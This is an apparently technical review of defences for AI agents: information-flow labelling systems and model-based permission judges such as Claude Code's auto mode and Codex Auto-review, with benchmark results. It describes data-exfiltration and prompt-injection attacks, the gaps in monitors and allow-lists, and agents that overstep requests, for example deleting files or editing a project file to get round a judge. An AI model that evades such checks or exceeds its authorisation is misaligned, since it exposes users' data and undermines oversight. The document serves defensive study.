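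In Microsoft's example, which involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. The mail includes a preview of quarterly sales from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco on its own. It could reply to him if Priya had copied him on the preview.

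### One post, two descriptions of the channel

The contract summary shows where this calculation depends on outside information. Call the six members of the purchasing team *T*. The company's lawyer may also read the contract. Suppose the agent also draws on a price history that the team shares with one colleague in finance. The summary's permitted readers are then

*L* = (*T* ∪ {lawyer}) ∩ (*T* ∪ {finance colleague}) = *T*.

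The agent proposes to post the summary, with its price-comparison link, to the team's channel. The table shows the check for two descriptions of that channel.

| | Channel members only | Channel members and link preview |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted readers of the post, *L* | *T* | *T* |
| Readers of the sink, *S* | *T* | *T* ∪ {site's operator} |
| In *S* but not in *L* | Nobody | Site's operator |
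| Verdict | Allow | Block |

Both columns have the same message, sources, labels and rule. They differ only in the description of the sink, which in the second column also includes whoever runs the server that answers the preview request.

In the terms used earlier, *L* is an estimate of the allow-set *A(f)* and *S* is an estimate of the eventual audience *E*. The tracker computes *L*, but somebody has to provide *S*. If they provide only the apparent recipient *R*, taint tracking will allow every downstream leak in which *R* was entitled to the data.

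Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams gets part of *S* by calling a tool that lists the channel's current members. That list would include a partner's employee who joined last week but not an integration that copies posts elsewhere. The policy can also call other read-only tools, so a company could look up integrations if its chat service offered a tool for listing them.

Microsoft suggests treating any rendered link to a host outside an allowlist as a public channel. In the contract example, the four paragraphs could then go to the team without the link. But data can still leak through allowlisted hosts, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed by sending data through hosts that Microsoft had approved.

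Researchers encountered hidden sinks before agents existed. In 2018, Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld studied IFTTT, a web service that links people's apps through small automations of the form "if this happens, do that". *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reviews their findings. An automation might copy a user's new photos to the user's own online storage by giving the storage service a web address where it can fetch each photo. A malicious author of the automation can instead supply an address on their own server that contains the photo's private address. When the storage service contacts that server, the author learns where the photo is. Another version of the attack inserts an HTML tag that contains such an address.

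The apparent recipient is the user's own storage, so a check with *S* = {user} would pass. Bastys and colleagues considered two remedies. "Breaking" the flow keeps private data and freely built web addresses apart, which is simple but stops harmless automations. "Tracking" the flow blocks an address only if private data went into it. That is more precise but works only if the designer has recognised web addresses as sinks.

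### Planning before reading

Two designs from 2025 put labels into the agent itself. The first is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, only one of which ever sees untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how the parts work together:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
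- A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from emails, web pages and other untrusted content.
- An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that looks at the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the contract summary, the plan would be to read the contract, have the quarantined model summarise it, and post the result to the team's channel. Text hidden in the contract can't add a step or change the channel, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the file. But the quarantined model reads the hidden text and may put the link into the summary. The policy function for posting would then allow the post if it compares the people allowed to read the summary with the channel's members.

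According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with task performance comparable to that of an undefended agent.

The design relies on an interpreter that tracks every dependency, and the existing one does not. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, accepts a criticism by Garby and colleagues that a variable can keep a "trusted" label even when its value depends on an untrusted condition. This happens especially when the program skips a branch that would have assigned the variable a new value, as in Denning's example. Untrusted data can also steer the program from one planned branch to another, and an outsider may be able to see which branch it took. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose dynamic types and exceptions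 make information flow hard to analyse, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

*SPA* (2026) makes every step inside a branch or loop inherit the label of the condition that controls it, so an email the agent sends only if a credit check fails would be as restricted as the credit check. It also keeps labels between sessions, from one user request to the next.

### Hiding data from the planner

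*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from a team at Microsoft designed to let an agent choose each step after seeing the results of the last one. In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced the model's answer. To avoid this, when a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

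The agent can ask a quarantined model a question about the hidden text, and the answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions. The agent can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. For example, to find out whether an email contains a meeting request, the agent can ask for a yes-or-no answer and open only that answer. An attacker who controls the email then controls only one bit of what the planning model sees, which is too little to contain an instruction.

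Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo, pairing each user task with attacks from the same environment. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. They reached these counts after a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but Costa and colleagues discounted them, partly because the scoring can count an attack as successful when a policy has blocked the call.

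The protection made the agent less useful. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that agents completed with OpenAI's stronger o1 model and no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

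The basic agent completes an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments without policy checks and 44% with them, while FIDES completes 61% with checks. Hiding data therefore recovers a good part of the loss. Costa and colleagues call the remaining loss modest and report a 6.3% gap between FIDES and the basic agent, but they measured that gap with policy checks off for both. With its checks on, FIDES is about 23 percentage points below the unprotected agent. Many of the failures are by design. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file, such as a landlord's notice about the rent, and do what it asks, and FIDES won't move money because an untrusted file says to. The questions to the quarantined model also add turns, which take time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues did not optimise this.

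The perfect security score depends on correct labels. In the test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field. A company has no list of the fields that attackers will target. It also has to work out who can read each item. FIDES infers an email's readers from its addresses, "though it may have been shared more widely", as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They likewise describe the readers of a sink as an email's recipients or the participants in a group chat, which are the readers listed in the left-hand column of the channel example.

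They also treat answers to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls. The EchoLeak attack leaked data through an answer. The policy engine can check answers too, but someone has to decide that displaying text to the user is a risk.

Microsoft has since added experimental support for these labels to GitHub's command-line agent and connector, and to its own framework for building agents. The connector labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both a stranger's issue and private code can no longer post publicly by itself, which blocks the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. Coverage is still partial. To add another service to Microsoft's labelling gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels through the tool,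 and write or choose a policy for it.

### When everything becomes restricted

Combining labels can only make them stricter. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent opens a letter from the personnel office that only she may read. The conversation's reader set shrinks to {manager}, and an hour later the agent can't post the canteen menu to her team. This is over-tainting, or label creep, and in a permission system it means a high false-block rate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes its end point, where every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. In the FIDES tests, the basic agent fell from 87.6% to 17.1% on Slack tasks, which shows how quickly this can happen.

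Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated systems of agents and varied the agents' number, types and connections. Some arrangements lost less usefulness than others, but none of these design choices could fully prevent the loss.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way on an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good tradeoff for ordinary office data, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate, and a wrongly dropped label stays off for every later step.

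The remaining option is declassification, which means deliberately letting data reach more readers than its label permits. Any useful system needs it, since even a press release starts as a confidential draft. The difficulty is deciding who or what may authorise declassification.

FIDES can base the decision on how much information an answer can carry. A policy may allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from restricted text but block free text from the same source. This works for one answer but not for many, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify one price among 1,024.

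A second criterion is whether an attacker could have influenced the decision. Robust declassification lets the system release restricted data only when the tool call comes from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user then intended the release. FIDES's benchmark policy for emails and channel messages first checks the readers and looks for untrusted links. If either check fails, it still allows the call if the model chose it without reading anything untrusted. Similarly, Microsoft's sample Teams policy allows a post from a trusted context regardless of who is in the channel. Otherwise, it asks the user about any member who isn't a permitted reader.

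The contract summary would pass both policies. The manager asked for the post, and an agent like FIDES would choose the channel without opening the contract, so the call would count as trusted even if the hidden summary contained an attacker's link. Adding the site's operator to *S* would make no difference, because a trusted context overrides the comparison. FIDES also has a stricter policy that requires both a trusted context and permitted readers, but in the benchmark Costa and colleagues applied it only to adding people to calendar events.

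The assumption behind robust declassification is reasonable for the recipients the user named. A manager who tells her agent to send a confidential file to a consultant presumably wants the consultant to have it. The assumption is much weaker for people who would receive the file without her knowledge. A better rule would let a trusted request override the label for the apparent recipient but nobody else in *S*.

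Some newer designs restrict the release of data. In *Agent libOS* (2026), each approval covers a single release of one exact payload to one destination, so an agent can't reuse permission for a harmless summary to send a different one. The design explicitly does not cover what a recipient does after delivery. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence of where data came from, but the model's explanation can't authorise a release by itself.

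### Paraphrase, influence and memory

Labelling whole conversations is crude, but tracking individual facts is harder. Ordinary taint tracking follows values as they are copied through a computer's memory, and a language model doesn't copy values that way. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, April 2026) distinguishes three ways data passes through an agent. The model may paraphrase it, so that a patient's diagnosis appears in a report with none of the original wording. The data may influence a decision without appearing in the output, as when a poisoned search result makes the agent call a different tool. Or the agent may save the data and use it days later in another session, like the steel price in the purchasing agent's notes.

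Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for all three in the log of a finished run. It keeps a graph of where each piece of content came from, including content that went through memory. For each call to a sink, it checks the arguments against the earlier sources, first for exact or partial copies and then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces one source in the history with neutral text and has a model judge from the edited history whether the agent would still have made the call.

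To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source reaches or influences a sink. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios. The version of FIDES they compared it with missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

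The FIDES baseline flagged 54% of the scenarios with a flow and 53% of those without, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a flow existed. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. According to Cai and colleagues, the baseline treats a known path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow.

Costa and colleagues describe FIDES differently. In their design, a model's output inherits the label of everything in its context, so a paraphrase keeps the label. If the model chooses a tool call after reading a poisoned search result, that call is also untrusted, and the policy for consequential actions would block it. Cai and colleagues nevertheless list this case as one that FIDES misses. It is less clear how well FIDES handles memory. Its formal model labels what tools write to storage, but those labels help only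 if the software saves them between sessions. TaintBench is therefore weak evidence against FIDES, though it is good evidence against matching paths between tools.

The point about influence does apply to how FIDES handles secrets. Costa and colleagues guarantee only "explicit secrecy", which covers the contents of a call but not the fact that the agent made it. Someone who can see which tools an agent uses may still infer part of what it read. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

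NeuroTaint also differs in that it audits a run afterwards, taking an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. It can therefore detect that the price of steel has left a company but can't prevent it. Most of its misses came from text that the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory, which are the cases that conservative labels handle best.

### Who enforces the policy

FlowSeal, from September 2026, deals with people who get private data out of an agent by asking in the right way. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) devised three such attacks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, none of which uses prompt injection. In one, an outsider shares a page and invites the agent to fill in its section. In another, the outsider lists true and false statements about someone and asks the agent to delete the errors, which confirms whatever remains. The third makes the request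 in one channel and collects the answer in another. The table compares FlowSeal with a defence that gives the agent detailed instructions about checking identity and consent.

| Attack | Sensitive items leaked, instructions only | Sensitive items leaked, FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the errors | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask in one channel, collect in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

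The instructions fail because the agent applies them only after recognising a request for private data, and filling in a shared page doesn't look like one. FlowSeal instead uses ordinary code to intercept every call that writes or shares something. The code tracks which protected records the agent has read and sorts destinations into trusted, forbidden and unknown. For an unknown destination, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks under FlowSeal and 44.7% under the instructions. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items under another model-based defence and none under FlowSeal.

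Shim and colleagues say that earlier label systems don't solve this problem, and that in FIDES the language model performs "all policy enforcement". The FIDES paper contradicts the second claim. In its published algorithm, the model proposes a tool call, and the planning loop, which is ordinary code, tests the call against the policy and aborts it if the test fails. In the paper's experiment, switching off the policy checks let 21 attacks through, which could not have happened if the model had been enforcing the policy.

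A narrower version of the criticism is valid. FIDES lets the model decide which variables to open and which calls to propose, and its permissive policy allows a disclosure that the model chooses in a trusted context. If a company labelled a colleague's messages as trusted, that colleague could persuade the agent to disclose something and the policy would allow it. FIDES should block the disclosure to an unauthorised reader if the messages are labelled as untrusted or the stricter policy is used. Nobody has tested this. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES because, they say, it has a different purpose and doesn't fit their benchmarks.

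FlowSeal can also miss downstream effects, because it always permits writes to trusted destinations. If the purchasing team's channel were on the trusted list, FlowSeal would let the contract summary go out with its link, without passing it to the checking model.

FlowSeal also depends on a model more than its paper's title suggests. Its code ensures that a check takes place before data goes to an unknown recipient, but a model decides the result, and the proof of confidentiality does not cover that model's errors. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that blocks all protected data for unknown recipients, agents completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that lets everything through, the shared-page attack leaked 24.9% of sensitive items. FlowSeal's caution also blocks legitimate sharing. In a separate test where the data's owner was willing to consent, it delivered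 32.7% of the items it should have shared, while the defences based on instructions or model-run filters delivered between 61% and 86%.

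## Letting a model judge the action

FlowSeal uses a model only to judge whether a text gives away protected records, while Claude Code and Codex can leave the whole decision about an action to a model. Claude Code does this in auto mode, which Anthropic released as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

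The judge examines only the calls that auto mode's tool and file rules haven't already allowed, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token meaning "block" or "allow". Allowed calls run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the same model rereads the input and writes out its reasoning before it decides. Most calls pass the first stage, so the agent rarely has to wait for the reasoning.

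Anthropic instructs the judge to evaluate an action's real-world impact and not just the text of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge has to consider what the script does. The judge also treats a chain of commands as one action. This comes close to judging an action by its downstream effects, but it covers only the effects that the judge can infer from the session, which contains the script but not a list of the chat channel's integrations.

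The judge then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, looks for exceptions, and checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

Several rules depend on what counts as outside the trust boundary. By default, the judge trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Users can widen this boundary by listing their company's repositories, storage and domains. According to Anthropic, the judge treats any destination not on the list as a possible leak. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging composed a command to post it on GitHub's site for code snippets. Auto mode blocks this because the user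 may consider the script confidential.

The boundary is still a list of destinations, though, and has the same weakness as other such lists. If the purchasing manager's company lists its chat service as trusted, any post to the team's channel counts as internal, regardless of the channel's previews, integrations or archives. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the judge may allow risky actions when it lacks context about the user's environment.

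Agents that delegate work need extra checks. Inside a helper agent's session, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task would look like the user's request. The judge examines the task when the main agent hands it over, and can refuse it. When the helper finishes, the judge reviews its whole list of actions in case hidden instructions took it over partway through, but can then only attach a warning to the results. The warning may protect the main agent, but it comes too late to stop a message the helper has already sent.

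### What the judge doesn't receive

The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations because an agent could persuade the judge to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes tool results, because hidden instructions usually arrive in them. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

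When Anthropic added the explanations and the tool results, the judge became less accurate on actions that overstepped the user's request. With the tool calls alone, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the judge can't tell where a value came from. Suppose an agent cancels "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the name in a list of the user's own jobs or invented it, and the call is the same either way. Anthropic accepts this in return for resistance to prompt injection.

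When the risk is exposure, the judge's input doesn't show whether the data was confidential. In the contract example, that input would be the manager's request, the call that opened the contract, and the post with its link. The judge could detect that the link points to an outside site and has a number in its address. But the input wouldn't show whether that number is the price in the confidential draft or a list price from the supplier's public website. A taint tracker would have this information, but it can't assess whether the post is a sensible response to the request.

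*Same Action, Different Justification* tested judges on pairs of runs that ended in the same action, where only one run had reached it by an authorised path. Judges that received only the tool, the target and the parameters scored near zero on pairs that depended on how much authority someone had delegated. Auto mode's judge also reads the user's messages and the earlier tool calls.

### Anthropic's results as counts

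Anthropic published error rates for three sets of tool calls. The counts below follow from its percentages.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real actions that overstepped a request | Harmful calls let through | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful calls let through | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

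The second stage cleared about 810 harmless calls that the first stage had flagged. It also cleared 39 attempts to send data out and five or six of the real oversteps, all of which the first stage had caught. This is probably a good trade-off for an employee who would otherwise face 850 interruptions, but it shows that careful reasoning made the judge more lenient toward harmful calls as well as harmless ones.

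Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is uncertain because 9 misses in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

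The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set cannot include an exposure that nobody noticed, such as a post that an integration copied to a partner. The synthetic attempts include posting sensitive data to web addresses, pushing code to untrusted repositories and putting credentials in URLs. In cases like these, the wrong destination is visible in the call itself, so the rate of 57 in 1,000 is weak evidence about calls whose apparent recipient is fine.

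When the judge refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Claude Code brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Because the agent can continue after a refusal, a mistaken block does little harm, but an agent pursuing a harmful goal also gets several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that detects a harmful goal once will often detect it again.

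### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026 Trębacz and colleagues described Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart for Codex. It runs when the agent asks to do something beyond its sandbox, such as reaching a blocked site, or makes a call to an outside service that needs approval. The reviewer is a second Codex agent, which at the time used GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer does receive tool outputs, along with the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the contract example, it could find the price in the contract's text and, with a suitable tool, check what the channel is connected to. The drawback is that it reads the same outside text that may have misled the agent.

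The reviewer rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, describes four levels of risk. Low and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. Authorisation therefore matters most for actions the reviewer rates as high-risk. If the reviewer considers only the six colleagues in a channel, it will probably rate a post there as low-risk, and whether the manager would have agreed to the wider audience may never affect the result.

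In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 that reached it and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

To estimate misses, Trębacz and colleagues used mainly synthetic cases and reported recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer caught:

- **Overstepping the request:** 90.3%, or about 97 misses per 1,000 cases.
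- **Prompt injection:** 99.3%, or about 7 misses per 1,000. This covers running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, recall falls to 90.2%, mostly because the reviewer considered the extra cases not serious enough to block.
- **A hard monitoring benchmark:** 96.1%, or about 39 misses per 1,000. Here the reviewer succeeds if it would refuse any action in a whole run.

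The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. This comparison assumes that any action a person approved was harmless, but Trębacz and colleagues introduced the reviewer partly because people approve commands without understanding them. The staff and the reviewer could have made the same mistake in some of these cases.

Trębacz and colleagues do not expect "deterministic guarantees" from such a reviewer, which also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

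### Looking up where a push will land

In August 2026 Anthropic announced changes to auto mode, including a check on the eventual audience for an agent's code. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, software now determines whether the destination repository is public, private or trusted and passes the result to the judge. The text of a push command can be identical in all three cases, but code that is safe in a team's private repository would be exposed in a public one. Previously, the judge had to guess the type of repository from its name.

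This kind of lookup improved both error rates in the invented set of 1,000 calls at the start. It also applies to any of the leaked screenshots that agents pushed to public repositories. But a contractor or an integration may still be able to read a repository marked "private". The check also runs at the time of the push, so it can't account for the team making the repository public in July. It covers code hosting, and Anthropic did not announce an equivalent for chat channels, calendars or shared folders.

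The judge also received explicit rules that distinguish secrets from other confidential information and set out where each may go. A third change added a category of refusals that the user can't override. This category now covers sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

These hard refusals address the most common cause of the earlier misses, misread consent, because they apply whether or not the user consented. They aren't fixed rules in the earlier sense, because a model still decides whether a call counts as sending data outside. Ordinary block rules are weaker, because a developer's exception can override one the company has set. Anthropic therefore advises companies to put absolute prohibitions in the deny rules that run before the judge.

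### Attacks built to get past the judge

Some of these changes came out of a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public or private and the new data rules. Apollo tested the strengthened judge on a second set that Anthropic had never been able to access.

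On the second set, the new judge caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because one set was held out, this is good evidence of a general improvement, and it fits the idea that a judge needs facts from outside the call. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the visibility check's contribution is unknown. Anthropic also cautions that the 7% rate applies to attacks designed to defeat the judge, not to ordinary use.

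Anthropic commissioned a second test from Trajectory Labs. The test covered 72 prompt injection scenarios with goals such as stealing data or committing fraud, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

The zero result is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because the agents resisted nearly every attack without it. With every permission check off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models in only 0.09% of attempts on average, or about 2 in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attackers who tune against the current system might do better. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. On 26 August, according to Crosley's *Claude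 Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode.

### Requests that leave out the limits

The worst results come from tests without an attacker. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old files or cancelling stale jobs, and varies how clearly each request identifies its target. A typical vague request is "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". An answer key lists which jobs the agent may and may not touch. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

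| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the judge examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the judge | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent deleted the job's entry from the project file that listed the jobs. These edits were not attempts at evasion. They had the same effect as the command but fell under the exemption for files in the project folder, which still applied when *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode in October.

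One family of tasks, deleting old files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Auto mode still missed 37 of the other 58 unsafe actions (64%), so that family alone doesn't explain the high rate. Auto mode also made little difference to how many of the 128 tasks agents completed safely, which was 42 with it and 38 with no permission checks.

These tasks involve destruction rather than exposure, and Ji and colleagues leave open whether the same gap can also leak data, as in the earlier example of a server that publishes every saved edit. The test used one agent model and simulated commands. Another model applied the answer key and agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 cases.

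A follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of these misses came from missing instructions. It tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same 128 requests. Claude Code's judge approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's 78 of 84 and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. But 132 of these 143 out-of-scope actions broke only a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, a user might have asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files.

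By Anthropic's strict standard, a judge should block a target that the agent chose for itself, but no judge could have known these particular rules. Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request stating whose files the agent could change, in which environment and for which component, and then replayed the recorded actions. The three products' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and their false-block rates also fell.

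They also varied what the judge could read, using one common procedure with nine different models. These are the combined miss rates:

| Input to the judge | Original request | Request with the rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus current facts about each target | 59% | 1% |

More facts didn't help when the request left out the rule, because a judge that doesn't know ownership matters can't make use of knowing who owns a file. The facts did help once the request included the rule. For cancelling jobs, where the command contains only an identifier, the miss rate with the rule was 60% without tool outputs and 4% with them. This difference measures the value of the provenance information that auto mode gives up. It does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that tool results made its judge worse,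 because Anthropic tested real requests, which rarely state such rules, and Yang and colleagues did not put hidden instructions into what the judge read.

Yang and colleagues did not test for missed cases of exposure, but their result suggests that the purchasing manager's judge would need both a rule, such as "contract prices may go only to the purchasing team", and a description of who receives anything sent to the channel. The hard part is getting the rules, because a real user would have to think of them in advance, whereas Yang and colleagues derived theirs from the answer key.

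Codex's two ratings caused a separate problem. In one replay with the rules added, its reviewer recognised that 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions had little authorisation. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action seemed small or reversible. This leniency may be tolerable for restarting a service, but it would be a poor rule for disclosures, which can look minor and can't be reversed.

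### The same action with and without permission

A judge that has learned that refunds are risky can look accurate without checking who authorised one. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be permitted while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws that delegation. A judge that always allows or always blocks the action gets half the cases wrong.

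Two of eight judges decided all 160 test cases correctly. Three others let through between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, let through 72 forbidden actions. This is unsurprising because the text of an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive.

Some judges looked safe only because they gave no usable answer. When Jing and colleagues prompted a small model to give its reasons in a fixed structure, all 80 forbidden actions were blocked, but 58 of them only because software couldn't read the reply. Only 10 of the 80 lawful actions went through. After the researchers forced the reply into a valid format, the model still blocked every forbidden action and allowed 71 lawful ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave Claude Code's judge a stronger model. Its misses fell from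 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to do the second-stage review, which Claude Code treats as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Requiring a second judge to agree can prevent wrong approvals, but it can also block many legitimate requests. On 1,215 questions taken from formal access policies, the best single judge wrongly approved one forbidden request and correctly approved 757 of 767 permitted ones. Adding a second judge removed the one wrong approval, along with 171 correct ones.

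The agent's own model also decides what is authorised, before any judge is involved. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of requests, one of which the agent should carry out and the other refuse. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague, and the memo's author is a verified member of staff in one case and an unverified outsider in the other. Without the information that distinguishes them, the two cases in a pair look identical, and models got both right in 5.8% of pairs, which is just chance variation.

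With a source label on each tool result and a list of what the user may do, the models got both right in 49% of cases. Labels like those that taint trackers produce can therefore help both a model's judgement and a fixed check. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of authorised requests. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%, because a permission system can't carry out an action that the agent never proposes.

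### Why the miss rates are so far apart

Published miss rates for these judges run from under 1% to 93%. Differences between the products explain only part of that range, because the rates also depend heavily on the mix of cases tested. Auto mode missed 5.7% of obvious attempts to send data out, while its judge missed 70.3% of ambiguous operations requests. At those rates, a test with 900 of the first kind and 100 of the second would give an overall miss rate of about 12%, and a test with 500 of each would give 38%.

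The definition of an error matters as much. Anthropic's 52 oversteps are actions that a person noticed and objected to. The operations benchmark counts any departure from a rule its designers wrote, even if the user never mentioned that rule. Both standards are defensible, but the first leaves out harm that nobody noticed, and the second includes decisions that a careful human reviewer with the same information might also have gotten wrong.

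Studies also differ in which actions they count. The 81% includes file edits that the judge never examined. Including them is right for a user who wants to know how much auto mode stops, but misleading for someone choosing a model to act as judge. False-block rates also depend on which actions are counted. Auto-review's 7 refusals are 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of everything the agent did.

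Attack tests measure a combination of two things:

attack success rate = share of attempts in which the agent proposes the harmful call × share of those calls that the permission system lets through.

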